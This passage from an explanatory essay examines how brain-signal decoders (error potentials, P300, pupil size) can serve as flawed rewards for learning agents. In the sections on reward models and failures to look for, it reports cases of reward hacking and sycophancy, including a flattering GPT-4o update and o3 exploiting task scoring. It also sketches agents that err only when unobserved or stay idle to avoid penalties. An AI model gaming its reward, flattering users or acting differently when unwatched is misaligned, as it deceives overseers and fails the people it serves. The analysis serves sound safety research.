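A useful reward would penalise a broken bottle more than a clumsy movement. Iturrate's experiments with robot arms gave mixed results on decoding the size of an error, and other studies conflict. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, Spüler and Niethammer made a cursor veer off by 45, 90 or 180 degrees and didn't find the larger responses they expected for larger deviations. However, *Wronger than wrong* (2017), in which people watched an avatar reach for a glass, argues for a graded response. If a decoder reports only that an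 error occurred, the agent loses more reward for brushing past a box three times than for knocking a bottle off the table once.

Gradual errors are also harder to detect. Omedes and colleagues, also covered in that review, compared sudden and gradual deviations of a cursor and found no clear error pattern for the gradual ones, though a detector trained on sudden errors could still pick up some of them. A robot arm that drifts towards a glass may therefore lose less reward than one that lurches towards it, even if both end up equally close.

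Poole and Lee note that feedback from the brain always takes some degree of focus, even though the person doesn't have to give it deliberately. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues raise the possibility that on some trials the brain produces no distinguishable error signal, in which case a better decoder can't recover one.

In Ehrlich and Cheng's guessing game, error potentials changed how a robot used its gaze. The decoder was 81.8% accurate on average, but some runs failed even with a decoder above 75%, so decoding accuracy isn't enough by itself. Ehrlich and Cheng suggest that poor attention or motivation may be to blame, but also that their algorithm learned so quickly that it could unlearn just as quickly. The failed runs therefore aren't clear evidence about attention.

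### Liking and alarm

Rewards based on interest have a related problem, because the P300 and the pupil both respond to things that matter to a person, whether good or bad. *Novelty is not surprise* finds that novelty, surprise and reward each contribute separately to the EEG at around 300 milliseconds. A strong response in this window may therefore come from novelty or surprise rather than reward.

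Even the direction of the effect can vary. *Processing of performance errors predicts memory formation* cites several studies in which more surprising events produced a larger P300. But in *The Effect of Static and Dynamic Visual Stimulations on Error Detection*, correct trials produced a larger P300 than errors, even though 60% of trials were correct. A decoder that treated a large P300 as a sign of a rare mistake would have tended to label correct trials as errors and errors as correct.

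Pupil widening also doesn't show whether a person finds something pleasant or unpleasant. In *The Pupil as a Measure of Emotional Arousal and Autonomic Activation*, Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) showed participants pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. The participants' pupils widened more for both the pleasant and the unpleasant pictures than for the neutral ones.

A child running into the road would probably cause a large P300, a wide pupil and a long look, so the car that earned +3 near objects its passenger found interesting would be rewarded for driving near the child. Combining the three signals wouldn't help, because they would all indicate strong interest. The car's experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its participants only counted harmless objects such as grand pianos.

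Poole and Lee suggest adding slower signals of emotional states, such as frustration or happiness, which can be classed as negative or positive. These signals would be better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single move. A decoder that used them would still have to establish that the agent caused the mood.

### Whose definition of an error

Decoder accuracy measures agreement with labels, which usually come from a rule, such as "the robot left the planner's shortest route". The experimenter explains the rule to the participants, so they have good reason to react to violations during calibration, but they may want something else later.

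Suppose the rule agrees with what the person wants on 80% of moves, and published accuracy is measured against the rule. A decoder that reproduced the rule perfectly would score 100% but be right about the person only 80% of the time, while one that tracked the person's wishes perfectly would score 80%. A designer who chose between them by published accuracy would pick the first, even though the second is better at identifying what the person wants.

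The remaining 20% are mistakes on the moves where the person disagrees with the rule, and finding those moves is the main reason to record a brain signal. This may be why Iturrate's early robot arm learned less well from the volunteer whose chosen target had counted as a large error during calibration.

Luo and colleagues used a design that depends less on the experimenter's rule. As Poole and Lee describe it, the person watches two clips of an agent and silently decides which is better. The software then picks one at random, and an error potential indicates that it picked the clip the person did not prefer. Whether the choice is an error depends entirely on the person's preference. Errors are also as common as correct choices, which removes much of the confusion between responses to error and responses to surprise.

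Training such a decoder still takes some trials in which people state their preference, since the software can't otherwise label the EEG. These statements are the right source for the labels because the decoder is meant to learn what people want.

### Eye movements and muscles

The front of the eye has a positive charge relative to the back, so every glance changes the voltage at nearby electrodes, often by more than an error potential. Researchers can remove much of this eye signal, but not always all. Albrecht and Bellebaum, for example, removed one component per person that looked like blinks and vertical eye movements, and discarded segments with voltages beyond 100 microvolts. A sideways glance that added 30 microvolts could remain after both steps. This may matter little when comparing averages, but a decoder trained to find any difference between errors and correct moves could learn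 to use the leftover eye signal.

Suppose that during calibration people glance to the side after 80% of wrong moves and 20% of correct ones, because wrong moves leave the arm where they weren't looking. A decoder that detected only the glances would have a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and a decoder margin *J* of 0.6, as good as many genuine error decoders. It would keep this accuracy as long as the task stayed the same.

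The agent's movements affect where the person looks, and eye movements can change the decoded reward. A correct but fast movement towards the edge of the screen may provoke a glance that lowers the reward, while a wrong movement slow enough for the eyes to follow smoothly may go unpenalized. Training may therefore teach the agent to avoid provoking glances instead of doing what the person wants. Jaw and forehead muscle activity can distort the reward in a similar way, because a person may frown in disapproval but may also tense up because the motor is loud.

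Nobody appears to have observed an agent learning to exploit this. Iturrate and colleagues checked in 2015 whether their decoder relied on eye movements and found no sign that it did. A designer could also train a second decoder on only the electrodes around the eyes. If it did nearly as well as the full decoder, the full decoder's accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects judgements.

### What happens when an agent picks the highest score

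A fixed bias in the decoder does more harm when an agent optimises for the decoder's score. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate behaviours, and the true value of each to the person is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder's score for a behaviour is its true value plus a bias drawn from an independent bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Each behaviour's bias is the same every time, so a good but startling movement, for instance, always scores too low.

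The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51. The decoded scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), so the highest score averages 2.51 × √(1 + *s*²). On average, 1/(1 + *s*²) of that score is true value and the rest is bias.

| Bias *s* | Highest decoded score | True value of that behaviour | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
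| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The bias averages zero over all 100 behaviours, but it tends to be favourable for the one the agent picks, because a favourable bias helps a behaviour rank first. The larger bias also raises the score while lowering the true value.

More recordings reduce only the random noise. If each recording adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, and *s* is 1, the chosen behaviour has an average true value of 0.76 after one recording per behaviour, 1.47 after ten and 1.73 after a hundred, and no number of recordings can raise it above 1.77.

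Searching more candidates increases the overestimate. With *s* = 1, it is 1.09 for 10 candidates and 2.72 for 10,000. The true value of the top-scoring candidate also rises from 1.09 to 2.72, so in this example it is still the best choice. This depends on the biases following a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare.

If a decoder has a few severe blind spots, however, considering more candidates can lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose the decoder scores 99% of behaviours exactly but always gives the other 1% the top score, perhaps because they are too slow to provoke a reaction. Suppose also that the true value of those behaviours averages 0. With 10 candidates, there is a 10% chance that at least one is a blind spot, and the chosen behaviour has an average true value of 1.39. With 100 candidates, the chance rises to 63% and the average value falls to 0.92. With 1,000,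 the agent almost certainly picks a blind spot, and the average value is close to 0.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study this problem in general terms in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state *s* has a true reward R(s), but the agent observes only

observed reward = C(s, R(s)),

where C is an unknown function that may change the reward differently in each state. They judge an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

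An impossibility result shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every case. Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. This is because different worlds can look identical to the agent. For example, if a robot arm stands still and the decoder finds no errors, the person may be content or may just not react to inaction. The agent observes the same rewards either way, so it can't learn which is true, however long it trains.

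The result assumes that anything is possible, which is very pessimistic. But Everitt and colleagues also show that an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail almost completely when only a few states are corrupt and most states are good. The learner looks for the highest observed reward, which may be in a corrupt state.

Their main remedy is to learn a state's reward partly from evidence gathered in other states. If at most *q* states are corrupt and at least 2*q* + 1 states provide evidence about a reward, most of that evidence is sound. With two corrupt states, for example, five states are enough. In practice, a person could judge a recording of the arm later, when the movement can no longer startle them.

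A second source helps less if it shares the first one's bias. In the example with 100 candidates, a decoder with *s* = 2 gave a true value of 1.12. Averaging it with an equally biased but independent decoder raises this to 1.45, but only to 1.17 if the two biases have a correlation of 0.8. EEG and pupil width may be closer to the correlated case, since both respond to surprise. Asking the person is therefore likely to add more than attaching another sensor.

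Another remedy is to choose at random among the behaviours with high scores instead of always taking the highest. In the blind-spot example, choosing randomly from the top 10 of 100 candidates raises the average true value from 0.92 to about 1.6. But with a perfect decoder, the same method would lower the average considerably, from 2.51 to 1.73.

### Evidence from reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a flawed reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then selected language-model answers that scored well on the smaller models, or trained the language model to produce such answers. Because the large model defined the true score, they could measure it exactly.

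The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the system picked the best of *n* answers, the change in true score followed

d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. For *n* = 100, *d* is 1.9. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and further selection lowers it. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

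Recent cases show that this also happens outside artificial tests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks.

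The 2026 results described earlier are less consistent. Egashira and colleagues found that a single persistent flaw in a checker could destroy a model's accuracy, while Zhang found that weak tests did almost no lasting harm to small models in short runs. The difference seems to depend on whether the model finds a flaw that increases its reward, and how long it has to exploit it.

Agents trained on brain signals have had little opportunity to exploit their decoders' errors. Moving a cursor 100 times along nine squares can't reveal much about the decoder. The lack of spectacular failures in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how a robot with many possible movements and weeks of training would behave, especially if the robot can query a learned model of the person's reactions without limit instead of relying on the person.

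### Failures to look for

The table separates what researchers have observed from what the theory predicts.

| Failure | Why the reward would favour it | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doing little | An agent that doesn't move provokes few reactions | Yes, in the car rewarded by a predicted pulse; not established for error potentials |
| Making mistakes when the person isn't attending | Unnoticed errors produce no error potential | No |
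| Avoiding harmless surprises | Surprises and errors produce overlapping responses | Only the overlap, not an agent that avoids surprises |
| Making mistakes slowly | Gradual errors have no clear pattern in the EEG | Only the missing pattern, not an agent that exploits it |

Inaction is tempting partly because most systems treat the absence of an error potential as approval. Poole and Lee compare this to the presumption of innocence, and describe the alternative of treating it as no feedback. With rewards of 0 and −1, however, an agent can still gain by standing still. If the decoder flags 20% of correct moves and 5% of pauses, moving correctly costs 0.15 more per step than pausing. A task reward has to make up that difference. (The robot-arm study that reported over-caution at a high neural weight had results too noisy to settle whether this happened.)

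An agent can exploit lapses of attention only if it has some information about whether the person is watching, such as a camera image or the time since the session began. Suppose the decoder has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% when the person is watching, and 30% and 10% when they aren't. With rewards of +1 and −1, a wrong move receives 1.2 less reward on average than a correct one in the first case and 0.4 less in the second. If a shortcut that the person dislikes adds 0.6 points of task reward, the agent will learn to take it only when the person isn't watching. A simple defence is to use eye tracking to discard feedback from moments when the person is looking elsewhere. Poole and Lee also suggest using gaze to check whether the agent or some distraction triggered the signal.

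If a robot takes an unfamiliar but better route, the person may be startled the first few times and then get used to it. But if the robot loses reward for those first attempts, it may stop taking the route before the person gets used to it. The route would then remain surprising, and the robot would keep avoiding it.

An experimenter could test for all four failures before training by showing the person examples of each and comparing the decoder's output with what the person says afterwards. Average task scores won't reveal them because, as Poole and Lee note, an agent can score better on a task while doing it in a way the person didn't intend.

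### Explicit ratings and task rewards

A fair objection is that deliberate ratings are also proxies for what a person wants. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner, 2023) argues that methods for learning from people wrongly treat their feedback as correct apart from random noise. Feedback also varies with personality, context, fatigue and motivation. OpenAI's flattering model learned partly from ratings that people gave deliberately by pressing buttons.

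A person who gives a rating can think before answering. They can object to a robot that does nothing, or approve of a movement that made them jump. If ratings are less biased than the decoder, giving the decoder too much weight makes the result worse. Suppose ratings have a bias of *s* = 1, the decoder has an independent bias of *s* = 2, and a person rates all 100 candidates. Ratings alone lead to a true value of 1.77. Weighting the two sources equally lowers it to 1.67, while giving ratings four times the decoder's weight raises it to 1.87.

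The decoder is more useful when people can't rate everything. If the person rates only the decoder's ten highest-scoring candidates, the one they rate highest has an average true value of about 1.7, compared with 1.09 if they rate ten candidates at random. Rating those ten works nearly as well as rating a hundred. The person can also reject shortlisted behaviours that the decoder overrated, but they will never see good behaviours that it always scores badly.

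A task reward can also keep the agent close to what the person wants, as the collision penalty did for the navigation robot. But when a preference appears only in the brain signal, no other part of the reward can make up for the decoder's mistakes about it.
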